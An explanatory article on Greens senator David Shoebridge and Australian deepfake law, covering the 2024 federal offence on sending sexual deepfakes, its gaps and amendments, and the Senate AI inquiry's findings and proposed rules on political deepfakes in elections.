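# David Shoebridge on deepfakes: Australia's sexual deepfake law and AI in elections

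## Who is David Shoebridge, and what did Australian law say about deepfakes in early 2024?

David Shoebridge is an Australian politician who represents New South Wales in the federal Senate and leads the Australian Greens, a left-wing environmental party with about 12 per cent support in most polls. In 2024 and 2025 he spoke for the party on deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos or sound recordings of real people, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). He argued that Australian law was too weak on both sexual and political deepfakes. Parliament passed a law on sexual deepfakes in August 2024 but had not passed one on political deepfakes by the May 2025 election.

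### From the bar to the Senate

According to his official NSW Parliament biography, *Mr David Shoebridge*, Shoebridge graduated from Sydney University with an honours degree in law in 1995. He then spent two years as a judge's associate in the Family Court, nearly five as a solicitor and more than seven as a barrister. He sat on Woollahra Council in Sydney from 2004 to 2012. In September 2010 he took over a vacant Greens seat in the Legislative Council, the state's upper house, and held it until April 2022. Much of his work there was on committees. He chaired the Public Accountability Committee for almost three years and served on an inquiry into how technological change was affecting work.

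Shoebridge won his Senate seat in 2022. The Greens have no ministers, but each of their members of parliament speaks for the party on a set of subjects, called portfolios. His included justice and digital rights from June 2022, and information technology and home affairs from March 2024, according to Pearls and Irritations' *David Shoebridge* (2024). A bill that makes it a crime to send fake sexual images involves both justice and digital rights, so he spoke for the Greens on it. He was also on the Senate's Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee, which examined that bill in July and August 2024 (the "bill inquiry").

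On 27 March 2024, Shoebridge became deputy chair of a second body, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (the "AI inquiry"). The post gave him a role in running the inquiry, but he had only one of six votes on its findings. The Parliament of Australia's *Members* page lists two Labor senators, including the chair, Tony Sheldon; two from the Coalition, the alliance of the Liberal and National parties then in opposition; one independent; and Shoebridge.

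Adam Bandt led the Greens until he lost his seat in May 2025, and Larissa Waters succeeded him. Shoebridge became leader on 30 September 2026, when Waters stepped down because of ill health, according to Michael West Media's *Greens reveal new leader after former head steps down* (2026). He has kept the AI portfolio as leader. The party's general position is that Australia needs binding law on AI. When the Australian Greens (2026) announced him as their AI spokesperson that September, he called for an AI Act and a Minister for AI.

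### Why sexual and political deepfakes raise different questions

The word "deepfake" combines "fake" with "deep learning", the branch of machine learning behind the technique. In the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* (2024), the first chapter of the bill inquiry's report, the committee quoted the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, on how deepfakes are made. A typical deepfake combines machine learning with face-tracking software, which lets its maker stitch a false face onto real footage and control what the person appears to say or do. The committee added that open-source tools now let people with little technical skill produce convincing results.

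A sexual deepfake shows a real person naked, or in a sexual pose or act. It is wrong because the person has not consented. Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, called the sharing of such material "a damaging and deeply distressing form of abuse" in his speech introducing the government's bill, *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024* (Dreyfus, 2024). The harm occurs even if everyone knows the image is fake, so labelling it would do little for a woman whose colleagues are passing it around. Lawmakers therefore have to consider what the sender knew of the person's wishes, and which uses to exempt, such as a police investigation or a court case.

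A political deepfake puts a candidate or other political figure into political or electoral material. Consent is a poor test for such deepfakes, because satirists do not ask ministers for permission and few people think they should. The main injury is to voters, who may believe that a candidate said something they never said. Any law against political deepfakes must also comply with the Constitution, in which the High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication. The federal parliament's electoral matters committee reviewed the cases in *Trust in the electoral system* and explained that a law may restrict political communication if it is "reasonably appropriate and adapted" to a legitimate end compatible with representative government. The court has accepted election integrity as such an end. But the law has to separate deceit from parody and opinion, and somebody has to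 apply that distinction during a campaign.

In its *Opening Statement* (2024) to the AI inquiry in May 2024, the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which runs federal elections, described a "dilemma" between freedom of expression and protecting citizens from being misled.

Some deepfakes are both sexual and political. Deakin Law School told the AI inquiry that deepfakes are a particular problem for women in public life. In the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on democracy* (2024), the committee quoted the legal scholar Clare McGlynn, who has said that people use deepfake pornography to harass women politicians and make them seem less serious. Such fakes are a matter for the criminal law on sexual images whether or not an election is on.

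### Sexual images: the law before the 2024 Act

Federal criminal law applies to online conduct through offences that involve a "carriage service", meaning a phone or internet service. The basic offence, in section 474.17 of the Criminal Code, is using a carriage service to menace, harass or cause offence. Until September 2024, the federal offence aimed at sharing an adult's sexual images was an aggravated version of this basic offence. A prosecutor had to prove the basic offence and also that the offender had committed it by transmitting "private sexual material". The maximum sentence was six years in prison, or seven if courts had already made certain civil penalty orders against the offender under the Online Safety Act 2021.

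The word "private" made the offence hard to apply to deepfakes. Material counted as private only if the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy. That test suits a leaked photograph taken in a bedroom, but it fits poorly when someone puts a woman's face, copied from her public profile, onto the body of an actor in a commercial film. The woman was never filmed, and the actor expected an audience. The government's explanatory memorandum conceded that an expectation of privacy "may not attach to the depiction of the victim". This was a doubt about how the offence applied, and the memorandum did not call sexual deepfakes lawful.

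The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian government targets sexually explicit deepfakes* raised the same doubt and a second one. The offence was only an aggravated form of the one in section 474.17, so a case about a sexual image had to start from that section's broad language about menace, harassment and offence rather than from the lack of consent.

Separate federal offences dealt with child abuse material, including material generated by AI. The states and territories also had their own laws against distributing intimate images. According to Mondaq's *The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*, many of these state and territory laws were broad enough to include synthetic images, though this was "largely untested".

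Victims also had a civil remedy, and here the law was clearer. The Online Safety Act prohibits posting, or threatening to post, an intimate image of someone without their consent. The eSafety Commissioner can formally warn the person responsible. She can also order the person who posted the image, the social media service or the company hosting it to remove it. Posting the image or ignoring a removal notice can bring a fine of 500 penalty units, the unit federal law uses to set fines. That comes to $137,500 at the January 2023 value of $275 a unit.

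This scheme also requires circumstances in which an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy, but the Commissioner told the bill inquiry that it covers synthetic images as well as unaltered ones. It does not cover making them, so someone who produced a sexual deepfake and kept it without threatening anyone was outside the civil scheme. The old criminal offence did not apply to that person either, because it required transmission.

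### Elections: who is speaking, and how to vote

Australia had no comparable scheme for political deepfakes. Two provisions of the Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918 came closest, but Parliament had not written either with fakes in mind.

The authorisation rule in section 321D requires "electoral matter" to name whoever is responsible for it. Electoral matter is material whose dominant purpose is to influence votes. According to the AEC's *Authorising electoral communications* (2026), the rule is meant to let voters know the source of communications likely to influence their vote. The exceptions listed in the AEC's *Is an authorisation required?* include news reporting, satire, academic and artistic content, and personal communications.

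The authorisation rule does not require content to be true. The AEC told the AI inquiry that AI-generated content would not breach section 321D as long as it carried the right authorisation. A party could publish a fabricated video of an opponent, put its name and address at the end, and comply. The video would breach the section only if those details were missing. In October 2024, Shoebridge wrote in *Additional comments from the Australian Greens* that a properly authorised deepfake of the Prime Minister saying something he never said would be legal. The AEC's evidence supports him on the authorisation rule. The victim might still be able to sue for defamation, but a damages claim is unlikely to finish before polling day.

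The second provision, section 329, covers a narrow kind of deception. It bans publishing or distributing anything likely to mislead an elector "in relation to the casting of a vote". The offence applies only from the issue of the writs, the formal orders that start an election, until the last moment someone can enter a polling booth to vote. The maximum penalty for a person is three years in prison, a fine of 100 penalty units, or both. Defendants have a defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the material was misleading.

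The courts have read those words about casting a vote strictly. According to the AEC's *Misleading or deceptive electoral advertisement and other communications* (2023), this reading comes from a 1981 High Court decision, *Evans v Crichton-Browne*, which the Federal Court followed in 2010. The section therefore covers the act of voting but not the political judgment that comes before it. It can be a crime to tell people to fill in the ballot paper the wrong way, but it is not a crime to lie to them about a rival's policies.

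The law does cover signs like those in *Garbett v Liu* (2019), which the Federal Court held were misleading. The signs were purple and white, close to the AEC's own colours, and stood beside real AEC signs on polling day. They told readers in Mandarin that the correct way to vote was to put one party first. The court required only a real chance of deceiving any elector, even a gullible or naïve one.

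Under this test, a cloned voice of the electoral commissioner telling people to tick a single box would probably breach section 329, but a fake video of a party leader promising to cut pensions probably would not, even if it changed many votes. Some cases are less clear. The AEC considers that a sign showing one party's candidate in another party's branding is likely to mislead voters about how to vote for that candidate, and a fake video in which a candidate appears to have changed parties might breach the section for the same reason.

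Enforcement was also weak. The AEC can ask someone to stop, refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police or seek a Federal Court injunction, as can candidates. But no law required anyone to label AI-generated electoral material, so the AEC expected to depend on others to identify it. In May 2024 it told the AI inquiry that it lacked the legal tools and technical capability to deal adequately with false AI content about the voting process, the only subject on which section 329 gave it a rule to enforce.

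Australia also had no general federal rule against lying in political advertising. Parliament enacted one in 1983 and repealed it the following year. South Australia has had such a law since 1985 and the Australian Capital Territory since 2020. Both laws cover advertisements containing statements of fact that are inaccurate and misleading "to a material extent", but not opinions. Labor and the Greens told the federal electoral matters committee that they supported truth-in-advertising laws. The Liberals and the Nationals opposed such laws, partly because nobody had given them a detailed proposal.

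### What a minor party could do in the Senate of 2024

A bill becomes law only if both houses of parliament pass it, and Labor had a majority in just one of them, the House of Representatives. The Senate has 76 seats, so with everyone voting a bill needs 39. Labor began 2024 with 26 senators and had 25 after Fatima Payman left the party in July. The Greens had 11. Even together they were short, and needed a few independents or members of smaller parties. The Coalition's votes, on the other hand, were enough by themselves to carry a government bill. The Greens therefore had bargaining power over bills that the Coalition opposed, and very little over bills it was happy to pass. (That changed at the 2025 election, which left the Greens with the sole balance of power, as The Nightly's *Australian news and politics live* reported.)

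A senator who wants to change a bill moves an amendment to its text, and the change takes effect only if a majority of the Senate votes for it and the House agrees. A second reading amendment, which senators attach to the vote on the principle of the bill, states the Senate's opinion, for instance that the government should do more. It can embarrass a minister and put a position on the record, but it does not change the bill's text, and the government can ignore it.

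Committees take evidence and make recommendations, which the government is free to reject. Members who want to add to a report, or criticise it without formally opposing it, can attach additional comments; those who reject its conclusions can attach a dissenting report. Neither changes the committee's recommendations. The distinction is not always clear. Coalition senators James McGrath and Linda Reynolds attached a *Dissenting report* to the AI inquiry's interim report, but referred to their own remarks in it as "additional comments". Shoebridge used additional comments to propose a temporary ban on political deepfakes, which the committee had not adopted.

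### From the bill to the election

Dreyfus introduced the sexual deepfake bill on 5 June 2024. The Senate sent it to committee on 27 June, and the committee held a single public hearing on 23 July, with a report due by 8 August. Parliament passed the bill on 21 August, and Dreyfus announced its passage the same day in *New criminal laws to combat sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* (2024) came into force on 3 September. The AI inquiry issued its interim report on AI and democracy in October. Its final report followed in late November and made 13 recommendations, according to Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024). By 28 March 2025 the government was in caretaker mode for the election, and Australians voted on 3 May.

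## What did the 2024 sexual deepfake law change, and what did the Greens say it left undone?

Since 3 September 2024 it has been a federal crime in Australia to send a sexual image, video or recording of an adult by phone or internet without that person's consent, whether the material is real or fake. The 2024 Act replaced an older offence that depended on privacy. The Greens supported the change but thought it would achieve little without better policing. They also objected that it did not ban making sexual deepfakes, and tried to exempt children under 14.

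### The offence and its exceptions

The Parliament of Australia wrote four elements into section 474.17A of the Criminal Code. A prosecutor must prove that:

- the accused used a carriage service to transmit material of another person;
- that person is, or appears to be, 18 or older;
- the material shows, or appears to show, the person in a sexual pose or sexual activity, or shows a sexual organ, the anal region or, if the person is female, her breasts; and
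- the accused knew that the person did not consent to the transmission, or was reckless about whether they did.

"Transmit" includes publishing, advertising and making material available, so the offence covers uploading a video to a website as well as texting it to a friend. The offence applies only to images of adults because separate child abuse offences cover images of children.

Recklessness includes giving no thought to consent, so someone who forwards a fake nude of a colleague to a group chat has no defence in saying they never considered whether she consented. The prosecutor does not have to show that the sender meant to humiliate her, or that anyone believed the image was real.

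The maximum sentence is six years in prison, as it was under the old offence. It rises to seven years if the sender also made or altered the material, or if courts have already made at least three civil penalty orders against the sender under the Online Safety Act for posting intimate images or ignoring certain removal notices. Prosecutors may rarely be able to use the provision on prior orders. In the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*, which sets out the evidence to the bill inquiry, the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said she knew of nobody who had offended more than three times. Her office settles most cases informally, out of court. Several victims' groups wanted the threshold lowered to one order.

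The law has four exceptions. A person may transmit the material to help enforce the law or investigate a breach of it, for court or tribunal proceedings, or for a genuine medical or scientific purpose. The fourth exception covers any transmission a reasonable person would consider acceptable, given the content, the circumstances, the vulnerability of the person shown, their relationship with the sender and the effect on their privacy. The defendant has to point to evidence that an exception applies.

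The fourth exception is important because the offence has no privacy test and is therefore broad. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Chapter 1* reports that the Scrutiny of Bills Committee, which checks bills for their effect on rights, asked whether the offence might cover non-sexual nudity in real photographs and noted that "sexual pose" was undefined. The Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, told the bill inquiry that the wording could apply to innocuous conduct and leave police and prosecutors to decide what was a crime. The Attorney-General's Department replied that the reasonable-person test would protect socially acceptable material.

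### The gap in the old law

The Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, the federal prosecutor, questioned whether the old privacy test fitted deepfakes. It gave the bill inquiry the example of a woman's face placed on a publicly available pornographic video, which it thought would generally not be "private sexual material". The old offence would have applied if the offender had instead altered a sexual picture that she had shared in private. Whether the sender had committed that offence could therefore depend on where the original material came from, which makes no difference to the woman.

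The Coalition was not convinced. In *Additional Comments by Senator Paul Scarr*, Scarr pointed out that the 2018 law's supplementary explanatory memorandum had given almost the same example of what the law would cover: a face from an innocuous picture placed on another person's body. He asked why a person would have no expectation of privacy about having their face attached to pornography, and noted that the prosecutors had cited no case to support their view.

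The Law Council agreed with the prosecutors that the old offence might not apply to deepfakes, but it thought the basic offence of using a carriage service to menace, harass or cause offence was "likely to be engaged". So people who sent sexual deepfakes before September 2024 were probably already committing a federal crime, though a vaguer one that did not mention consent. The 2024 Act was still useful because it settled a legal doubt that could have caused a prosecution to fail.

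### "A very, very small thing"

Shoebridge made much the same point on 21 August 2024, the day the bill passed. According to Hansard, the Australian Senate's official transcript, he said the bill did "a very, very small thing". He said it extended an existing offence to material made with technology, and that Parliament could have passed it "in an afternoon" after a quick committee process. He objected to the government, "from the Prime Minister down", presenting it as a major achievement.

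His description of the drafting was wrong. The Act repealed the old offence and the definition of private sexual material, and it changed the law for real images as well as fake ones. If a man sends his friends a nude photograph of a former partner, the prosecutor no longer has to prove that she had an expectation of privacy or that he was menacing, harassing or offensive. On deepfakes alone, "small" is a fair description because the Act mostly removed a doubt, although it also introduced a longer sentence for people who send material they made themselves.

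There is also a problem with the idea of passing the bill in an afternoon. The Law Council complained that its expert committees had not had time to consider all the issues. Its submission reached the bill inquiry a week after the only public hearing, so senators never questioned the council about how broad the offence was. The parties agreed on the aim, though, and in the week of the vote the independent senator David Pocock told the Canberra news site Riotact that the bill was caught in a "legislative logjam".

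### Would the police use it?

Most of Shoebridge's speech was about enforcement. He said police almost never used the existing offence. When women complained, he said, state police told them it was a federal matter, and federal police told them it was a state matter. He wanted specialist investigators and proper guidelines for working out who had sent an image and from which device. He argued that passing the bill would not make women safe without a change in police culture.

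He attributed these complaints to people who had contacted his office and gave no figures for charges or convictions. The bill inquiry did not supply those figures either. Ian McCartney, a deputy commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, said that his force had never charged anyone under 18 under the old law, but his statement did not cover adults. The Attorney-General's Department explained that state and territory police can investigate and prosecute the federal offence, and would often be the best placed to do so. If state police were turning women away, the law did not require them to, although state and federal police could each assume that the other would take the case.

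The government released a fact sheet for police on 12 September 2024, nine days after the Act began, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs inquiry*. That is much less than the specialist resources Shoebridge asked for.

The first person convicted under the Act was William Yeates, an Adelaide law student. In April 2026, 19 months after the Act came into force, he pleaded guilty to two counts of the aggravated offence, which applies to people who create the material they send. He committed the offences between October 2024 and February 2025, when he was 18, according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026). He had taken photographs from a young woman's social media account, including one from her Year 12 graduation, turned them into degrading sexual images and videos, and posted them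 online. The case closely resembles the prosecutors' example, since the sources were ordinary photographs in which she had no particular expectation of privacy.

In October 2026 the South Australian District Court sentenced Yeates to two years and three months in prison, but suspended the sentence on condition of a three-year good behaviour bond. According to The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026), Judge Anne Barnett took into account his youth, guilty plea, mental health diagnoses and low risk of reoffending. She also ordered him to pay the victim's medical expenses. Yeates had also admitted two counts of the older basic offence, which covers harassing or offensive messages. That offence is therefore still useful to prosecutors, as the Law Council had expected.

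The 19-month wait for the first guilty plea fits Shoebridge's prediction that the law would do little by itself, but it is weak evidence because criminal cases are slow and police can also charge people under state law or the child abuse offences. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) reported on a Brisbane man jailed over fake nudes of women and girls, so the Yeates case does not fully measure enforcement. Judging whether Shoebridge was right would require knowing how many women complained and what the police did about it.

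### Making a deepfake without sending it

Under the 2024 Act, a man who makes a sexual deepfake of a neighbour and keeps it on his computer commits no offence. Larissa Waters, who handled the bill for the Greens alongside Shoebridge, moved a second reading amendment on this gap. It failed, 12 votes to 23. Ten Greens and two other crossbenchers, Pocock and Tammy Tyrrell, voted for it, while Labor and the Coalition voted against.

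Many witnesses at the inquiry into the bill had asked for a separate offence of creating sexual deepfakes. Rachael Burgin, who runs a research and advocacy group on sexual assault, said that "harm is enacted at the point of creation". The legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak compared creating a deepfake to voyeurism, which can be a crime even if the victim never finds out and the offender never meant to share anything.

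Murray Watt, the minister handling the bill, answered that creating a sexual deepfake without sharing it was a matter for the states and territories. Under the constitution, the federal parliament can make laws only on certain subjects. It has power over phone and internet services, but no general power over what people do in private, so the new offence applies only when someone transmits the material.

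Some lawyers thought this was too cautious. Michael Bradley and Vinny Vijay told the bill inquiry that making AI content requires a carriage service anyway, which would give the federal parliament enough of a connection to legislate. That argument is strong for a website that turns an uploaded photograph into a fake nude, but much weaker for software that runs on someone's own computer. Jonathan Clough, a law professor, suggested making it an offence to access such material, or relying on the federal power over external affairs, which lets Parliament carry out international obligations. Sexual Assault Services Victoria accepted that there might be a constitutional limit and asked for consistent state laws instead.

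The committee recommended that the federal and state attorneys-general keep working on matching offences for creating sexual deepfakes, and the government agreed, but not every state moved quickly. In April 2025, eight months after Watt's answer, a report by the New South Wales parliament's research service found that making a sexual deepfake of an adult was still legal in the state, Australia's most populous. It also found that showing one to another person, or using one to blackmail someone face to face, might be legal. Mondaq's *The offence of producing or distributing deepfake porn without consent in NSW* describes amendments that aimed to fix these problems. The report's findings support the Greens' criticism, since leaving creation to the states left a gap for at least some time.

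The bill inquiry identified another gap in the new offence, which does not cover threats to send a sexual image, although sexual extortion was the form of image-based abuse people reported most often to the eSafety Commissioner. Federal prosecutors thought the basic offence of menacing or harassing someone could apply, but only to threats made by phone or online.

Federal authorities have since acted against "nudify" services, which use AI to remove the clothes from a photograph of a real person. In November 2025 eSafety (2025) announced that a company whose services received about 100,000 Australian visits a month had blocked Australians from using them. The regulator had acted under industry codes on child sexual abuse material, after students used the services to make images of their classmates. eSafety later reported that three services that left Australia in late 2025 had returned under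 a new owner, with safety measures that included mandatory age checks. Age checks may keep schoolchildren out, but by themselves they don't stop an adult from uploading a woman's photograph. By October 2026 eight of the most widely used services had withdrawn or added restrictions, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026).

Parliament then gave the eSafety Commissioner a more direct power. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported on the law's passage in late November 2026. The Commissioner can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites that are mainly for generating fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. This avoids part of the constitutional problem, because the notice targets an online service and nobody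 has to prove what a user did at home. A general-purpose image generator that can also produce nudes would probably fall outside the power.

### Children under 14

The age of criminal responsibility for federal offences is ten. Waters moved an amendment on behalf of Lidia Thorpe, an independent senator, to exempt anyone under 14 from the new offence. It lost by 12 votes to 24.

Shoebridge supported it with a speech about children in detention. The Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, had said in a radio interview that "by and large, children are not jailed in Australia". Shoebridge replied with figures for 2022–23 from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. On an average day that year, 828 people aged 10 to 17 were in detention, and 42 of them were under 14. About 600 children aged 10 to 13 spent time in detention at some point in the year. He argued that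 a new offence would add to these numbers and that First Nations children would suffer the most.

Anthony Chisholm, speaking for the government, said there were safeguards to ensure that any decision to prosecute a child was in the public interest and took the child's welfare into account. Some are substantial. For a child between 10 and 14, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the child knew the conduct was seriously wrong in a criminal sense. A senior federal prosecutor must also approve the case. Still, the Law Council wanted a firmer rule in the legislation, barring anyone from prosecuting a child under 16 without the Director's consent. Victoria and New South Wales already had such a rule.

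Shoebridge's figures show that Australia does lock up young children, but they cover every kind of offence, so they don't show how many would be detained for sending a deepfake. The amendment was also narrower than the debate suggested, because the new offence applies only to images of people who are or appear to be adults. The amendment would have exempted a 13-year-old who made and shared a fake nude of a teacher, but one who did the same to a classmate would still have faced the child abuse material offences, which had no such exemption.

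### Consent, cross-examination and the review

The Greens lost all of their own votes on the bill but decided two others. Michaelia Cash, who led for the Coalition, moved an amendment that would have kept the old offence and made clear that it could apply to altered material. Her main concern was that defence lawyers would have more room to question a woman in court about exactly what she had agreed to, because the government was making consent central to the offence while repealing its definition as "free and voluntary agreement". Cash thought this would be worst in "revenge porn" cases, where a victim may have agreed to share a picture with only one person. Some victims might refuse to face the questioning, and their cases would collapse.

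Watt replied that courts would give consent its ordinary meaning, and that the old definition had only helped them decide whether material was offensive. He accepted that the point about cross-examination was "valid", but said state courts had special rules to protect alleged victims of sexual offences when they give evidence.

Cash's concern applies much more strongly to real images than to deepfakes. The woman in the Yeates case had never agreed to any sexual picture, so there was little to ask her about, and because Yeates pleaded guilty, no jury had to consider consent. The problem also existed under the old law, where consent was already relevant to whether material was offensive. Nicole Lambert, who chaired a national association of sexual violence services, also wanted a definition of consent. She told the bill inquiry that the defence can exploit vagueness about it.

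Her alternative kept the privacy test, with an explanatory note to courts that a face placed on pornography only "may" carry an expectation of privacy. This would have reduced the doubt the prosecutors had raised, but not removed it.

The amendment failed by 30 votes to 31, with the ten Greens voting alongside Labor. Cash then moved that the minister commission a review of the new offences after two years, which failed by the same margin. One Green changing sides would have reversed either result, although the House could still have refused the change. No Greens senator spoke in the committee stage before these two votes. Their opposition to the review is hard to reconcile with Shoebridge's speech that morning. He had warned that the government would pass the law and claim it had fixed the problem, and a compulsory report on how the offences were working would have been one way to test that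 claim.

Under Cash's amendment, the minister would have received that report by early December 2026 and then had to table it in Parliament. The government instead accepted the committee's recommendation to review, after two years, only whether three civil penalty orders is too high a threshold for the aggravated offence. The two years ended in September 2026. When it accepted the recommendation, the government set no deadline for finishing the review and did not promise to publish it.

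## What did the Senate inquiry find about AI and elections, and what did the government do next?

In October 2024, the Senate's AI inquiry found that AI-made disinformation was close to certain at the next federal election. It asked for voluntary codes on labelling AI content before the election, but for no binding measures by then. The government does not appear to have produced any codes. In November 2024, it introduced a bill to ban misleading deepfakes in political advertising, but never brought it to a vote.

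### An early report on democracy

The Senate set up the inquiry on 26 March 2024 to examine the opportunities and effects of AI across Australian life. *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of the final report by the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, lists subjects ranging from bias and industry policy to energy use. They included the threat to democracy from generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings.

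The committee's report was due on 19 September, but on 17 September the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so that the committee could see what effect generative AI had on the United States election of 5 November. The committee published what it had gathered on democracy in an interim report on 11 October, ahead of an Australian election due by the following May.

Labor's two members were Tony Sheldon, the chair, and Lisa Darmanin, who joined in July, according to the committee's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). James McGrath and Linda Reynolds sat for the Coalition, and David Pocock was the independent.

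### What had happened in other countries

Tom Rogers, then the Electoral Commissioner, gave most of the overseas examples. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls, probably in a cloned voice of President Joe Biden, urging them to skip the state's primary. In India, an AI-generated video showed the dead politician M. Karunanidhi praising his son's leadership. In Indonesia, a deepfake showed the late president Suharto endorsing his old party. Pakistan's jailed former prime minister Imran Khan claimed victory in a video made with AI.

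The committee also cited a 2023 case from Slovakia, where a fake recording appeared to capture a party leader and a journalist discussing illicit election tactics. It noted that Donald Trump had posted deepfakes, including images of Taylor Swift and her fans supporting him.

The Biden calls and the Slovak recording could have deceived people about something that mattered to their vote, whereas viewers in India and Indonesia presumably knew that Karunanidhi and Suharto were dead. The committee cited no evidence that any of the fakes had changed a result. In its chapter on democracy, published by the Parliament of Australia, it concluded from these cases that there was a "near certainty" of similar attempts at the coming Australian election. The evidence supported that forecast, but gave little indication of whether the attempts would succeed.

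Witnesses had other worries. The legal scholar Andrew Ray pointed out that many Australians vote early, so a candidate targeted by a deepfake during early voting may have no time to reply before people vote. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation feared a "liar's dividend", in which wrongdoers dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake.

The AEC could do little about this beyond enforcing the narrow rules on authorisation and the act of voting. It could educate voters, and Rogers was pleased with its "Stop and Consider" campaign, which cost two cents per elector. About a fifth of the community recognised the campaign. The AEC also worked with social media companies to correct falsehoods about the voting process. But Rogers did not want it to rule on political content, because he saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality" if it had to decide what was true. The committee agreed that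 the AEC should not take on that role, so any stronger law would need a different enforcer.

### The five recommendations

The Parliament of Australia's *Interim report* (2024) opens with five recommendations. The only one tied to the 2025 election was for the government to implement voluntary codes on watermarking and credentials for AI-generated content.

A watermark is a signal that an AI model builds into whatever it produces. Most are invisible and detectable only by software designed to look for them, though some are labels that anyone can see. Credentials are a record attached to a file so that viewers can check where a picture or video came from and what has happened to it since. Under the Content Credentials standard, which Adobe helped to develop, the record can include the creator's name, the date and the tools used.

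Both methods work only if the AI company adds the mark and a platform or viewer checks for it. Someone who wants to deceive voters can use a model that adds no watermark, or remove a watermark that another model has added. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry body that favours watermarking, warned that bad actors might also create false watermarks, which could make genuine footage look artificial.

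A voluntary code is also weak because it applies only to those who sign it. Twenty-five technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already signed an international accord in February 2024 promising to counter deceptive AI content in elections. An Australian code would largely have consisted of similar promises from the same companies, while scammers and anonymous campaigners would not have signed it. The committee said it was "unconvinced" that voluntary measures would be enough in the end, but it did not think there was time to design and consult on a law before the election.

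The committee's second recommendation was for a thorough review of possible binding rules, including mandatory codes for AI developers, social media platforms and other publishers, and bans on political deepfakes during election periods. The committee wanted legislation before the election of the 49th Parliament, which is due in 2028. Information Age's *Misinformation in federal election a near certainty* reported this deadline correctly. InnovationAus' *Inquiry stops short of election ban on AI deepfakes* wrongly reported that the review was due before May 2025, when Australians elected the 48th Parliament.

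The main model for a ban was South Korea, which in December 2023 outlawed campaign deepfakes for the 90 days before an election. Authorities there identified 388 violations before the April 2024 vote. Edward Santow, of the University of Technology Sydney, told the committee that the South Korean government also gave the regulator enough resources to enforce the law, and that the regulator worked closely with platforms to remove material quickly. The committee thought a similar Australian ban raised unanswered questions about satire, the implied freedom of political communication, and who would enforce it.

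The committee also recommended that any law on political deepfakes fit with laws the government was already planning: truth-in-advertising rules, a bill on online misinformation, and the "mandatory guardrails" proposed in September 2024 for AI in high-risk settings. It recommended that those guardrails cover AI systems used in elections and politics, and pointed to the European Union's definition of high-risk AI, which includes systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election". That wording would apply more clearly to a tool built to persuade voters than to a general video generator that somebody uses to fake a speech.

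The last recommendation was that the government look at ways to improve AI literacy, including among parliamentarians and public servants. The Australian Library and Information Association had estimated that about 30 per cent of adults had low digital literacy.

### Why four of the six senators objected

Only the two Labor senators backed the report without reservations. *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election*, by the national news agency AAP, said that a majority of the committee had not endorsed the report. That is true of the report as a whole, but the objectors disagreed with one another. The Coalition feared that the government would legislate too quickly, while the crossbenchers feared that it would not legislate in time.

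McGrath and Reynolds based their dissent on four principles, including free speech and equal treatment of all political participants. The only recommendation they opposed outright was to fit deepfake laws together with the misinformation bill and truth-in-advertising rules, because they opposed both the bill and the rules. They did not object in principle to voluntary codes or to guardrails for electoral AI, but wanted to see how the United States fared first. They welcomed a review of binding rules, as long as it did not lead to a law rushed "to fit political timelines", and warned that a hasty law restricting speech would be a cure "worse than the disease".

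The Coalition senators mainly argued that telling truth from opinion is subjective and that voters should do it, not officials. This worry is reasonable for a claim that a rival's policy will push up rents, but weaker for deepfakes, because whether a politician spoke the words in a recording is a question of fact. The senators did not say which recommendation threatened equal treatment. Google's Lucinda Longcroft had been more specific at a hearing, where she said that nobody should be able to apply a deepfake law in a partisan way.

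Pocock argued in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* that Parliament should ban all generative AI content in election material before the 2025 vote. He wrote that Australia had held 47 federal elections without such content and could hold one more while it worked out permanent rules. His ban was broad enough to cover an AI-drawn background on a leaflet as well as a forged speech. That September, he had posted AI-generated videos of the Prime Minister and Opposition Leader to show how little the law did to stop them.

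Pocock also asked for mandatory codes and for truth-in-advertising laws, starting from a 2023 bill by Zali Steggall, an independent in the House of Representatives. Those laws would cover ordinary lies as well as deepfakes. He also wanted political parties to disclose where they collect personal data, how they will use it, and whether it could help train AI models.

Shoebridge wrote that the report "unfortunately fails to propose any urgent remedies", and he proposed a temporary ban on political deepfakes instead.

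### The bill that never reached a vote

On 18 November 2024, five weeks after the interim report, the government introduced the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* (Parliament of Australia, 2024). It would have banned anyone from authorising electoral material, including deepfakes, that was inaccurate and misleading "to a material extent". It would also have required a disclosure on material substantially created or modified with digital technology, even if it misled nobody.

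According to Brookes's InnovationAus article *Govt's election deepfake ban to 'languish' until 2026*, the ban would have covered advertisements, pamphlets and similar material that already needed authorisation, with exceptions for opinion, satire, art, education, professional news and private communication. It would therefore have dealt with the case Shoebridge complained about, a fake video of the Prime Minister that was legal because a party had put its name on it, but it would have done much less about an anonymous clip on social media.

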